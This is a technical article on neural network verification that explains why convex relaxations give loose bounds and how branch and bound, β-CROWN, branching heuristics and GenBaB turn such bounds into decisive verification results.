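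In the max network, the ReLU computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the formula gives two upper bounds:

y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂.

The inequalities y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂ hold for all inputs between 0 and 1. If y is 0, they hold because x₁ and 1 − x₂ are never negative. Otherwise y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ and at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides of the second inequality gives the exact bound, f ≤ 1. The triangle's upper line, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of the two inequalities. At (1, 1), the triangle allows y to be as large as 1/2, while the second inequality allows only 0.

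The improvement can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially. A neuron with 10 inputs may need 1,260 inequalities, and one with 20 inputs may need more than 1.8 million. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the inequality that a candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier can then add inequalities only as needed, either to a linear program or to a backward pass like CROWN's.

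Both versions were tested on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, leaving out images the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images verified for three of the networks. kPoly is an earlier verifier that relaxes groups of neurons jointly. The last row counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could verify more.

| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 neurons | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | MNIST, large convolutional |
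|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 359 | 652 |
| Backward pass with new inequalities | 279 | 390 | 691 |
| Linear program over triangles | 201 | 373 | 743 |
| Linear program with new inequalities | 429 | 398 | 771 |
| kPoly | 441 | 399 | 736 |
| Attack finds no counterexample | 842 | 482 | 831 |

On six of the seven networks, the improved backward pass verified more images than the linear program over triangles, and it was faster. For the network in the first column, it took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 50.5 for the linear program. So the barrier exists, but methods that run at a practical speed can exceed it. On the first-column network, the strongest method in the table still left about half of the possibly robust images undecided.

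### No network for max satisfies the triangle relaxation

The error of 0.5 might seem to be the fault of one badly written network. Many ReLU networks compute max(x₁, x₂), and perhaps the triangle relaxation is exact for one of them. Baader and colleagues proved that it is not. For every finite ReLU network that computes max, there is some box of inputs on which the triangle relaxation gives an inexact bound. The same then holds for every relaxation that relates one ReLU's output only to its own input, since none is tighter. (Baader and colleagues call these single-neuron relaxations. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use the phrase for their own method too, but the theorem does not apply to it.)

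The proof zooms in on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where max has its crease:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Some point on the diagonal therefore has a small box around it in which each ReLU either keeps its sign or changes sign exactly on the diagonal.
2. Within this box, Baader and colleagues replace the whole network, layer by layer, with one that has a single ReLU. They show that no replacement makes the triangle relaxation any looser.
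3. The simplified network must agree with max on both sides of the diagonal, which forces it to be x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
4. On a box with sides of length s, the upper bound for this network is too high by s/2. The bound for the original network is at least as bad.

It matters that the theorem asks for exact bounds on every box. If only the unit square is of interest, there is an easy way out. Let f be the usual max network and compute

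1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(f)).

This is a version of a step function that Baader and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. It leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so the new network also computes max on the unit square. Even plain intervals give the exact range there. The interval bounds are 0 and 2 for f, −1 and 1 for 1 − ReLU(f), and 0 and 1 for both the ReLU of that and the final output. But on the smaller square where both inputs run from 0 to 0.5, the extra layers do not tighten the triangle relaxation's upper bound, which is still 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

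The failure occurs even though the highest value of max on a box is easy to find. Raising either input never lowers max, so it is highest where both inputs are largest, and running the network once at that point gives the value. The triangle relaxation also does much better with a single input. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a network for which the relaxation is exact.

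### Joint relaxations fail too

Relaxing neurons jointly removes the error for max. It also gives the exact bound for any network with only one hidden layer, if the verifier computes the convex hull of that whole layer's inputs and outputs. This works because the margin is a linear function of the last ReLU layer's outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull.

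Mao and colleagues asked whether this extends to deeper networks. They considered the strongest possible layer-wise relaxation, which computes the full convex hull for every layer, however long that takes. They proved that it is still not exact in general. Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

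and the rest of the network computes

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

A ReLU network can do this because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v).

Before the ReLUs, the two sums add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. So when u₁ and u₂ are both positive, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1. Either can reach 2, but only when the other is 0. The reachable values form a triangle with a spike along each axis. In the drawing, x marks reachable points. The dots and the o mark points in the convex hull that no input can produce.

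```
u2
2.0     x
1.5     x     .
1.0     x     .     o
0.5     x     x     .     .
0.0     x     x     x     x     x

u1 =   0.0   0.5   1.0   1.5   2.0
```

The true minimum of f is 1. In the triangle, neither u₁ nor u₂ exceeds 1, so f = 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1. On a spike, the coordinate that equals 0 contributes 1 to f by itself.

At the point marked o, where u₁ = u₂ = 1, f would be 0. This point is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the network reaches from the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), so every convex relaxation of the first layer must include it. The input halfway between those two inputs, (−1, 0), actually produces (0.5, 0.5), where f is 1.

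Later layers cannot correct this error. A layer-wise relaxation builds the constraints for the second part from the set of values that the first part passes on, and sound constraints must accept every value in that set, including (1, 1). The relaxed minimum is therefore at most 0. For the property "f is above 0.5", the lowest margin is m* = 0.5, but the bound L is at most −0.5, so no layer-wise convex relaxation can prove the property for this network, even though it is true.

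Mao and colleagues show that the error has no upper limit by scaling up the network's output. Multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger, but the true outputs grow by the same factor, so the error is no larger relative to them. They also prove that the relative error has no upper limit. For any factor T, they construct a network whose relaxed output range is at least T times as wide as its true range. They have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

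### Padding the network

The relaxation failed because it handled the first layer and the rest of the network separately. A relaxation that covers several consecutive layers together would rule out the combination of u₁ = 1 and f = 0, which no input produces. If it covers the entire network, the bound is always exact, by the same argument as for one hidden layer. However, computing the convex hull for the entire network is no easier than the original problem.

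Suppose the relaxation covers a moving window that spans a fixed fraction of the layers, such as half or nine tenths. Mao and colleagues prove that no fraction below 1 is enough to make the bound exact for all networks. In the example above, we can insert layers between the first part and the second that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged. The padded network computes the same function. With enough padding, no window reaches from the first part into the second, so only the set of values for u₁ and u₂ connects them. The relaxation again has to include (1, 1), and the minimum is again at most 0.

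Adding padding layers also lengthens the window, but only by a fraction of the number added, so the padding eventually becomes longer than the window. Mao and colleagues count linear and ReLU steps as separate layers, which gives the example five layers. For a window that spans half the network, their formula gives a total of 12 layers, 7 of them padding, and the window covers 6. For a window that spans nine tenths of the network, it gives 60 layers, 55 of them padding, and the window covers 54.

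These networks are artificial, since people don't train networks with 55 idle layers, and a program that merged such layers before it started would undo the padding. The theorem concerns the worst case. For any fraction we fix in advance, there is some network for which it isn't enough. Mao and colleagues extend the result to other activation functions, including the logistic sigmoid and tanh. The padding can't consist of idle layers there, because these functions are not linear on any interval.

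### Making the bound exact by rewriting the network

Since the same function can have many networks, some of them harder to bound than others, a verifier might look for an easier one. Mao and colleagues show that an easier one always exists. Let A be the lowest and B the highest value of f on the input set, and replace the output with

A + ReLU(f − A) − ReLU(f − B).

When f lies between A and B, the second ReLU gives 0 and the expression equals f, so the new network computes the same function as the old one on the input set. The inputs of the two ReLUs differ by B − A, so the difference between their outputs lies from 0 to B − A. These linear inequalities hold for every value of f, so a joint relaxation of the two neurons keeps them. The relaxed output therefore stays between A and B, even if a loose relaxation lets f go outside that range.

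But to write down the extra layers, one must already know A and B, which the bound was meant to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is not practical.

They draw the theoretical conclusion from it that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network for which joint relaxations can be exact, whereas single-neuron relaxations cannot be exact for any network that computes max. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the clipping construction works for one input set fixed in advance, while the theorem of Baader and colleagues requires exact bounds on every box. For one fixed set, the nested ReLUs of the previous example, with A and B in place of 0 and 1, make even interval bounds exact for any network.

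Max is better evidence for joint relaxations. Mao and colleagues analyse a relaxation that takes all of a layer's inputs together with the output of just one ReLU. On the unit square, it produces the two inequalities derived earlier, y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂, which give the exact bound. Constructing it doesn't require knowing that bound beforehand. It also meets the stricter standard, because the output x₂ + y is linear in x₁, x₂ and y, so a relaxation equal to the convex hull of the values (x₁, x₂, y) can take is exact on every box. For a maximum of many inputs, the network can take the larger of the first two, compare it with the third, and so on, and the bound on the unit cube remains exact.

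k-ReLU, an earlier joint relaxation, does not make the bound exact for the max network. It groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one, so k-ReLU gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, 1.5.

### Deciding a property without an exact bound

The theorems are about whether the bound is exact, but a verifier needs only the sign of the lowest margin. For each relaxation, some network has a large error, but the error may be small on a particular network, or may not change the sign of a particular margin. Even in the example designed to make joint relaxations fail, the relaxed minimum is 0, which proves that f is above −0.1.

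How often the bound suffices depends heavily on the network. In the tests by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, the linear program with the new inequalities verified, without case splitting, 771 of the at most 831 images that could be robust on the large convolutional network. On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, it verified 429 of at most 842. Training explains at least part of the difference. The large network's developers had trained it with DiffAI, a method that rewards tight relaxed bounds, while the smaller network had no robust training. Salman and colleagues saw the same pattern and note that the barrier need not be a problem for someone who can choose how the network is trained.

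Someone who must verify a network without changing it does not have this freedom. Mao and colleagues conclude that a verifier that must decide every property cannot rely on a convex relaxation alone, and should use one only as a step in a larger procedure such as branch and bound.

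## How does branch and bound turn a loose bound into an answer?

On the unit square, f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a maximum of 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. That bound is too loose to prove that f is below 1.2. Branch and bound proves it by splitting the square into two regions and bounding f on each. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so f = x₁. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU outputs 0, so f = x₂. Neither input exceeds 1, so f is at most 1 in both regions, which proves the property.

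```
whole square         f <= 1.5    L = -0.3    undecided
 |
 +-- x1 - x2 >= 0    f = x1      L =  0.2    proved
 |
 +-- x1 - x2 <= 0    f = x2      L =  0.2    proved
```

One split was enough because the whole error came from a single unstable neuron, and that neuron is linear in each case. Networks with many unstable neurons usually need many splits, which form a tree of cases.

### The algorithm step by step

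*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each case as a pair: a part of the input set, and a list of ReLUs whose inputs have a fixed sign. The first case is the whole input set with an empty list. A typical verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. Attack the network, for example with PGD. If the attack finds an input with a negative margin, answer "falsified".
2. Compute a lower bound L on the margin over the whole input set. If L is positive, answer "verified". Otherwise, put this first case on a list of open cases.
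3. Take a case from the list and choose one of its unstable ReLUs.
4. Split the case in two. In one child, the ReLU's input z is at least 0 and its output is y = z. In the other, z is at most 0 and y = 0.
5. Compute L for each child. Also run the real network on the input where the relaxed margin is lowest, and answer "falsified" if the real margin there is negative.
6. Discard every child with a positive L, and put the others on the list.
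7. If the list is empty, answer "verified". If time has run out, answer "unknown". Otherwise, go back to step 3.

Bunel and colleagues first present the algorithm as a search for the exact minimum, which continues until the best upper and lower bounds almost meet. Deciding a property takes less work, because the verifier can discard a case as soon as its lower bound is positive.

### Why the smallest bound is valid at any moment

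Every input gives the chosen neuron some value of z, so every input belongs to at least one of the two children. The undivided cases therefore cover the whole input set, however often the verifier splits. One of them contains the input with the lowest margin m*, so the bound for that case cannot exceed m*. The smallest bound over all the undivided cases cannot exceed m* either.

Discarded cases also count toward the smallest bound, but the verifier does not have to store their bounds. Those bounds are all positive, while every open case has a bound of zero or less, so the smallest bound belongs to an open case as long as one remains. Once no case is open, all the bounds are positive, and so is m*.

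A verifier that runs out of time therefore still has a valid lower bound on the margin. This bound is usually better than the initial bound, and it never has to be worse, because a parent's bound also holds for its children.

### Splitting the input box instead

A verifier can also halve the range of one input instead of splitting on neurons. The table shows this for "f is below 1.2", where the verifier recomputes the triangle relaxation on each smaller box.

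| Part of the square | Upper bound on f | L | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.50 | −0.30 | Halve x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.03 | Discard |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.13 | Halve x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Discard |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.05 | Halve x₁ |
| 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.75, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.12 | Discard |
| x₁ ≥ 0.75, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.03 | Discard |

This takes three splits, while splitting the neuron takes one. A threshold closer to the true maximum, such as 1.01, would take more splits near the corner (1, 1), but the neuron split already gives the exact answer.

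Splitting the input has advantages, though. Each part is still a box, so an ordinary bounding method works on it unchanged, and no part can be empty. A smaller box also tightens the bounds on every layer, whereas fixing the sign of a neuron may not tighten the bounds on earlier layers.

The better method depends mainly on the number of inputs. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, Bunel and colleagues' best method split the input and solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. At each step, the method estimated which input to split to improve the bound most. This cut the number of cases by about a factor of ten compared with always halving the longest side.

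On MNIST networks with 784 inputs, the same method did much worse than a mixed-integer solver even on easy properties. Estimating the effect of each possible split takes longer when there are more inputs, and halving one pixel's range usually changes little. The method that did best on these networks splits neurons instead of inputs.

### Why the bound must use the split constraint

In the max example, the verifier needed only the new formula for f in each case. It did not use the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₁ ≤ x₂, because x₁ and x₂ are at most 1 on the whole square. In other problems, the new formula alone may not be enough.

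Take g = ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1. Its minimum is 0. The lower line with slope α = 1 proves this without a split, but the example still shows what can go wrong in a branch. In the branch where x ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so g = −x. If the verifier minimises −x over the original range, it gets −1 at x = 1, which is outside the branch. Adding the constraint x ≤ 0 raises the minimum to 0.

Here the verifier could shorten the range of x, but this doesn't work in general. A split on a neuron such as x₁ − x₂ cuts the square along a diagonal, leaving a region that is not a box, and splits on deeper neurons can leave even more complicated regions. A linear program can include the condition z ≤ 0 as another constraint, but CROWN's backward pass can't, because it ends by minimising over a box.

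Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a multiplier, much like the price μ in the dual calculation for the max network. Take any number β ≥ 0. In the branch where x ≤ 0, the product βx is never positive, so adding it can only lower the expression:

−x ≥ −x + βx = (β − 1)x.

The right-hand side is linear, and its minimum over the whole range from −1 to 1 is −|β − 1|. This gives a bound of −1 at β = 0, the same as without the constraint, and 0 at β = 1, which is the exact minimum. Values above 1 make the bound looser again, but every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

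The same step works for a split neuron in any layer. Suppose the backward pass has produced a lower bound on the margin that contains the term az, where z is the input of the split neuron. Then the verifier makes one change before it continues towards the input:

- In the branch z ≤ 0, it replaces a with a + β.
- In the branch z ≥ 0, it replaces a with a − β.

The verifier then replaces z with the weighted sum that defines it, so the constraint becomes part of the previous layer's coefficients. At the end, the verifier still minimises one linear expression over a box.

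Each split neuron has its own β. The verifier improves these multipliers together with the slopes α, using the same method as α-CROWN, and can again stop after any number of steps. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps per bound in their experiments. They prove that, for fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give exactly the same result as the linear program with the split constraints.

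### Contradictory splits

Without split constraints, a verifier can split every neuron and still fail to decide a true property. Xu and colleagues prove this with the same two-neuron network that Mao and colleagues use. The network is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, so its output is always 0. Suppose the property is "f is above −0.5", so the margin is always 0.5. Splitting both neurons gives four cases.

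| First ReLU | Second ReLU | f | L without constraints | L with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | z ≥ 0 | x − x = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z ≤ 0 | z ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z ≤ 0 | z ≥ 0 | −x | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| z ≥ 0 | z ≤ 0 | x | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last two cases, the neurons have opposite signs although they receive the same input. Only x = 0 satisfies both constraints, and there f is 0. A verifier that ignores the constraints minimises −x or x over the whole range, and both bounds are negative. No unstable neuron is left to split, so the search can't continue. Fast bound propagation on its own therefore doesn't give a complete verifier, even though each of its bounds is sound.

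Xu and colleagues restored completeness by calling a linear program when the fast method stopped making progress. Their verifier made this call when the list of open cases reached 12,000. The linear program detects cases that contain no input, and it finds the exact minimum in the others once every neuron has a fixed sign. Whenever the linear program closed a case, the verifier also tried to close the parent, since that removes every case below it in the tree.

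β-CROWN detects contradictions without a linear program. Suppose one neuron receives x and another receives x − 0.5, and a case requires x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. No x satisfies both. With the same β for both constraints, the two added terms are

βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β.

When the constraints in a case contradict each other, its lower bound grows without limit as β increases. The bound eventually becomes positive, and the verifier discards the case as proved. If the search for β stops too early, the case stays open, which wastes time but cannot lead to a false "verified". To make sure of the answer when every neuron has a fixed sign, Wang and colleagues use a line search, which chooses each step length so that β converges to its best value.

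### Fast bounds and many cases

Tighter bounds make the search tree smaller, and the verifier can also search a larger tree in the same time if its bounds are faster to compute. Wang and colleagues compared several combinations of bounding method and splitting rule on CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives averages for two of the networks, one with 3,172 ReLUs ("Base") and one with more layers and 3,756 ReLUs ("Deep"). BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

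| Bounding method | Rule | Base: time | Base: branches | Base: timeouts | Deep: time | Deep: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 |
| Xu and colleagues, no split constraints | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 |

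On the Base network, the linear program took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN with the same rule processed more than 2,000 branches per second. Hardware explains part of the difference, since β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and bounded about a thousand cases at a time. But on a single processor core, β-CROWN with FSB needed only 249 seconds per property.

Speed does not make up for very loose bounds. Xu and colleagues tested this on the easier properties of the Base network. Processing cases in large batches, but with fixed slopes α, took 587 seconds per property, compared with 522 for the linear program. Optimising the slopes without batches took 94 seconds, and combining the two took 12.

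The table's rows come from different programs, so they don't isolate the effect of the split constraints. Wang and colleagues also ran their own program with β switched off, on 200 images per network. The share of images verified fell from 41.5% to 33.0% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 70.5% to 66.0% on an MNIST network trained with PGD, where the average time rose from 21 to 49 seconds. The constraints help, but most of the images verified with them could also be verified without them.

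On the same MNIST network, a linear program using the triangle relaxation verified 14.0% of the images without splitting. A semidefinite relaxation verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. An attack showed that no sound verifier could exceed 76.5%. Thousands of ordinary bounds on small cases gave a better result here than one very tight bound on the whole problem, although the convex relaxation barrier still limits the bound for each case.

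Splitting also helped on the small MNIST network where the joint relaxation kPoly had verified 441 of the first 1,000 test images. (Wang and colleagues list the network with five layers of 100 neurons, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues with six.) With splitting, Wang and colleagues verified 699 images, out of at most 842 that could be verified, in a third of kPoly's time per image. A mixed-integer solver helped by tightening the bounds on hidden neurons before the splitting began.

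### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting on a badly chosen neuron produces two children almost as hard to verify as their parent. Ideally the verifier would bound both children for every unstable neuron and keep the best split, but with thousands of neurons this takes far too long.

BaBSR, the rule of Bunel and colleagues, estimates the improvement instead. For a neuron with bounds l and u whose upper line is in use, the main part of the score is

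|a| · u·|l|/(u + |l|),

where a is the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. The fraction is the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, so the score is high when a large gap meets a large coefficient. A smaller term accounts for the neuron's bias. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons. In the max network, a = −1, l = −1 and u = 1, so the score is 0.5. The real split raises L from −0.3 to 0.2, which is also an improvement of 0.5.

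The estimate is less reliable in other networks because it ignores how a split affects the remaining neurons. BaBSR was among the slower neuron-splitting methods on a set of small networks that Bunel and colleagues built with highly correlated neurons in each layer. On a reduced MNIST network, it lost its lead over a mixed-integer solver on the hardest properties. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the scores become poor guides after many splits.

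Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores only to make a shortlist. It then bounds the children of each candidate and takes the split that improves the bounds most. In the table above, FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 on the Base network and roughly halved the time. On the Deep network, it reduced the number of branches fivefold but saved less than half a second, because most properties there were already easy. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as the best rule available in α,β-CROWN and treats it as a special case of lookahead in which the verifier simulates one level of splitting before choosing a split.

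In their 2026 work on counterexample-guided branching, Li and colleagues instead measure each neuron's gap at the spurious counterexample from a failed bound and split where the gap is large. In their example, the two neurons described earlier, with input ranges of −2 to 18 and −4 to 4, have gaps of 1.0 and 2.0 at the counterexample. A rule that favours wide ranges would split the first neuron, but theirs splits the second, which contributes more to the failure at that input.

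### Updating the hidden bounds

A split can also make later neurons stable, but only if the verifier recomputes their bounds. An example is the max network with an extra neuron h = ReLU(f − 1.2). Before the split, the backward pass bounds the neuron's input between −1.2 and 0.3, so h is at most 0.3. After the split on x₁ − x₂, f is at most 1 in each case. Recomputing the range then gives f − 1.2 ≤ −0.2, so h is 0. If the verifier keeps the old range, it still uses the old upper line h ≤ 0.2f, which only bounds h by 0.2.

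Recomputing all the hidden bounds after each split takes time. Bunel and colleagues found that on the small aircraft networks, a method that did so still clearly outperformed Planet, a verifier by Ehlers that uses the same relaxation but does not recompute the bounds. On the MNIST networks, however, the method that recomputed them failed to solve a single easy property within 100 seconds. Wang and colleagues compute most hidden bounds only once, at the start, and afterwards update only those of the split neurons. This makes their bounds looser, but for most of their networks, using the saved time to examine more cases worked better.

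### Cutting planes and joint relaxations

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. One example is y ≤ 1 − x₂, which made the bound for the max network exact without a split.

In a larger network, a verifier can also obtain such inequalities from cases that it has already closed. Suppose it has proved the case in which two particular neurons are both on. If a counterexample exists, at least one of the two must be off. In the mixed-integer encoding, where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this gives

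a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

The relaxation allows fractions, so without this inequality it could set both variables to 0.8. Ruling that out may improve the bound in every other case where the two neurons are still unstable. BICCOS, a method from 2024, derives its cutting planes this way. Reluplex and Planet already used a logical version of the idea, which Bunel and colleagues call conflict analysis. The solver records combinations of splits that cannot lead to a counterexample and never tries them again.

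GCP-CROWN (2022) made general cutting planes usable in fast bound propagation by giving each inequality its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. MN-BaB (2022) brought joint relaxations of several neurons into branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) continues this work and explains that verifiers tighten the neurons' bounds after splitting to slow the growth of the search tree.

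A tighter relaxation reduces the number of branches by more than it reduces the running time. Two of the verifiers that Wang and colleagues compared ran on graphics processors and chose neurons with BaBSR, but one used inequalities of the kind that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues studied, while the other used a relaxation no stronger than the triangle. On the Base network, the stronger relaxation reduced the average number of branches from about 195,000 to 12,000, a factor of 16, but reduced the time only from 808 to 382 seconds. β-CROWN, which used the triangle relaxation, took 226 seconds despite needing half a million branches.

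### Clipping away parts of the input

When a bound fails, it may still have proved the property for part of the input set. For "f is below 1.2", the backward pass shows that

margin ≥ 0.7 − x₁/2 − x₂/2.

For any counterexample, this expression must be zero or less, so x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.4. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.4. The verifier can therefore discard the rest of the square and continue with the box where both inputs lie between 0.4 and 1.

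On this box, the ReLU's input lies between −0.6 and 0.6, the triangle is smaller, and the upper bound on f falls from 1.5 to 1.3. That is still too high, but repeating the argument shows that x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.8, so both inputs must be at least 0.8. On the box from 0.8 to 1, the upper bound is 1.1, which proves the property without splitting a neuron.

*Clip-and-Verify* applies this principle throughout branch and bound. Bound propagation already produces linear constraints, and the method uses them to shrink the input region of a case and to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons directly. It processes the constraints on graphics processors, without an external solver. The paper reports tighter bounds across several benchmarks and significantly fewer cases. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

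### Which case to take next

If a property is true, the verifier must eventually close every case, so the order in which it takes open cases doesn't affect the size of the tree, provided that the choice of neuron to split depends only on the case itself. If the property is false, the verifier can stop at the first real counterexample, so a good order may save most of the work.

Reluplex and Planet do not rank the open cases, while Bunel and colleagues take the one with the smallest bound first, which raises the overall bound as quickly as possible. A case with a very low bound is also a plausible place to look for a counterexample, although the low bound can equally come from a loose relaxation.

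*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) focuses on this choice and uses a rule from earlier work to select neurons, so the two can be combined freely. A perfect order matters less for verifiers that run on graphics processors, because they process many open cases at once. Xu and colleagues' program processed up to 400 at a time on the Base network.

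## Does the search always end, and how long can it take?

For a ReLU network, branch and bound always reaches a conclusive answer if it has enough time, because the network has finitely many ReLUs and the verifier never has to split the same one twice. But the search can take longer than anyone could wait, and with smooth activation functions it may never end.

### Why the search ends for ReLU networks

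Suppose the first round of bounds leaves k neurons unstable. Each split fixes the sign of one neuron's input, and all the cases below it keep that sign. Each path down the tree therefore has at most k splits, so the tree has at most 2ᵏ final cases, one for each pattern of signs.

Once a case fixes every sign, each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs 0. The margin is then a linear function of the network's input, the split constraints are linear inequalities, and the case is an ordinary linear program. An exact solver settles it in one of three ways:

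- No input satisfies the constraints, so the case is empty and the verifier discards it.
- The lowest margin is positive, so the verifier discards the case as proved.
- The lowest margin is zero or negative. The solver also returns the input where this occurs. The real network computes the same margin there, so this input is a counterexample.

There are finitely many cases and the solver decides each one, so the search ends.

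This proof assumes unlimited time and memory. It also assumes that the verifier enforces the split constraints. A verifier that doesn't enforce them can run out of neurons to split and still have no answer, as Xu and colleagues showed with two neurons that cancel. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but most solvers round their numbers.

### When the lowest margin is exactly zero

The network f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) has a maximum of exactly 1 on the unit square, so the lowest margin of the property "f is below 1" is 0. Splitting the network's one ReLU gives two cases, f = x₁ and f = x₂, and the exact bound L is 0 in both. The property is false, because f equals 1 at (1, 0).

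The claim "f is at most 1" is true, and some definitions use this weaker form. For example, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) calls a network safe if its output never exceeds the threshold. An exact solver can decide either version, but the program needs an explicit rule for zero. If it discards cases only when L is positive and accepts counterexamples only when the margin is negative, it reaches the bottom of the tree without an answer. A solver that rounds cannot reliably tell zero from a tiny nonzero number.

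Splitting the input box instead of the neuron never proves "f is at most 1". On a square with sides of length s and a corner at (1, 1), the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + s/2. Repeatedly halving the square brings this bound closer to 1, but the bound always stays above 1.

### Why smooth activations are different

With smooth activation functions, every kind of split has this problem. The sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and tanh are S-shaped curves that are not straight on any interval, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear.

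Take f(x) = s(x) + s(−x) for x between 1 and 2. The two terms always add up to 1. A verifier that encloses each curve separately between two straight lines misses this connection, and its lower bound on f is slightly too low:

| Range of x | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9884 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.9970 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.9993 |

Halving a piece reduces the error in its bound to about a quarter. One split is enough to prove "f is above 0.99", while proving "f is above 0.9999" takes 16 equal pieces. The claim "f is at least 1" is also true, but splitting never proves it, because the bound on every piece stays below 1, however narrow the piece is.

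More generally, the bounds approach the true minimum m* as the pieces of the input set shrink. If m* is positive, every piece eventually has a positive bound. If m* is negative, the margin is also negative at inputs close to the minimizer, and a verifier that tests a point in every piece eventually tests one of these inputs. The search can go on forever only when m* is zero.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, multiply and divide values that all depend on the input. A product xy remains nonlinear however often the verifier splits the ranges of x and y. If those ranges have widths p and q, even the tightest convex relaxation of the product is off by pq/4 at the centre, so splitting one range in half only halves the error.

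### How GenBaB splits a curve

A ReLU is split at 0 because only that split makes it linear on both sides. For a curved activation function, the verifier has to choose a branching point p between the neuron's bounds l and u. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, a method for choosing p that is now part of α,β-CROWN.

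The simplest choice is the midpoint. GenBaB instead looks for the p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Before verification starts, it computes the best p for a grid of (l, u) pairs and stores the results in a table. During the search, it looks up the closest pair, and uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. The table is built only once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

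GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the new bound for each candidate. It recomputes the backward pass only as far as the candidate neuron, then goes straight to the network's input using linear bounds on that neuron stored at the start. A direct extension of BaBSR, the older rule for ReLUs, drops the remaining linear terms at this point, which makes its estimates less accurate.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons each, using a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They excluded images that plain CROWN could verify and images on which an attack succeeded, so the table shows the number of successes among 100 relatively hard images. GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

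| Activation | No splitting | BaBSR rule, midpoint | GenBaB's neuron choice, midpoint | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing a better neuron. The optimised branching points add one image each for sigmoid and tanh, four for sine and eight for GeLU.

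Splitting helps less when the initial bounds are very loose. On an MNIST sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 62 of the first 100 images both with and without GenBaB, although up to 92 could have been robust. On one vision transformer, GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 3 to 72, out of a possible 92. Splitting only the network's ReLUs verified 70, so also splitting its other nonlinear operations added just two.

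### Could another algorithm always decide?

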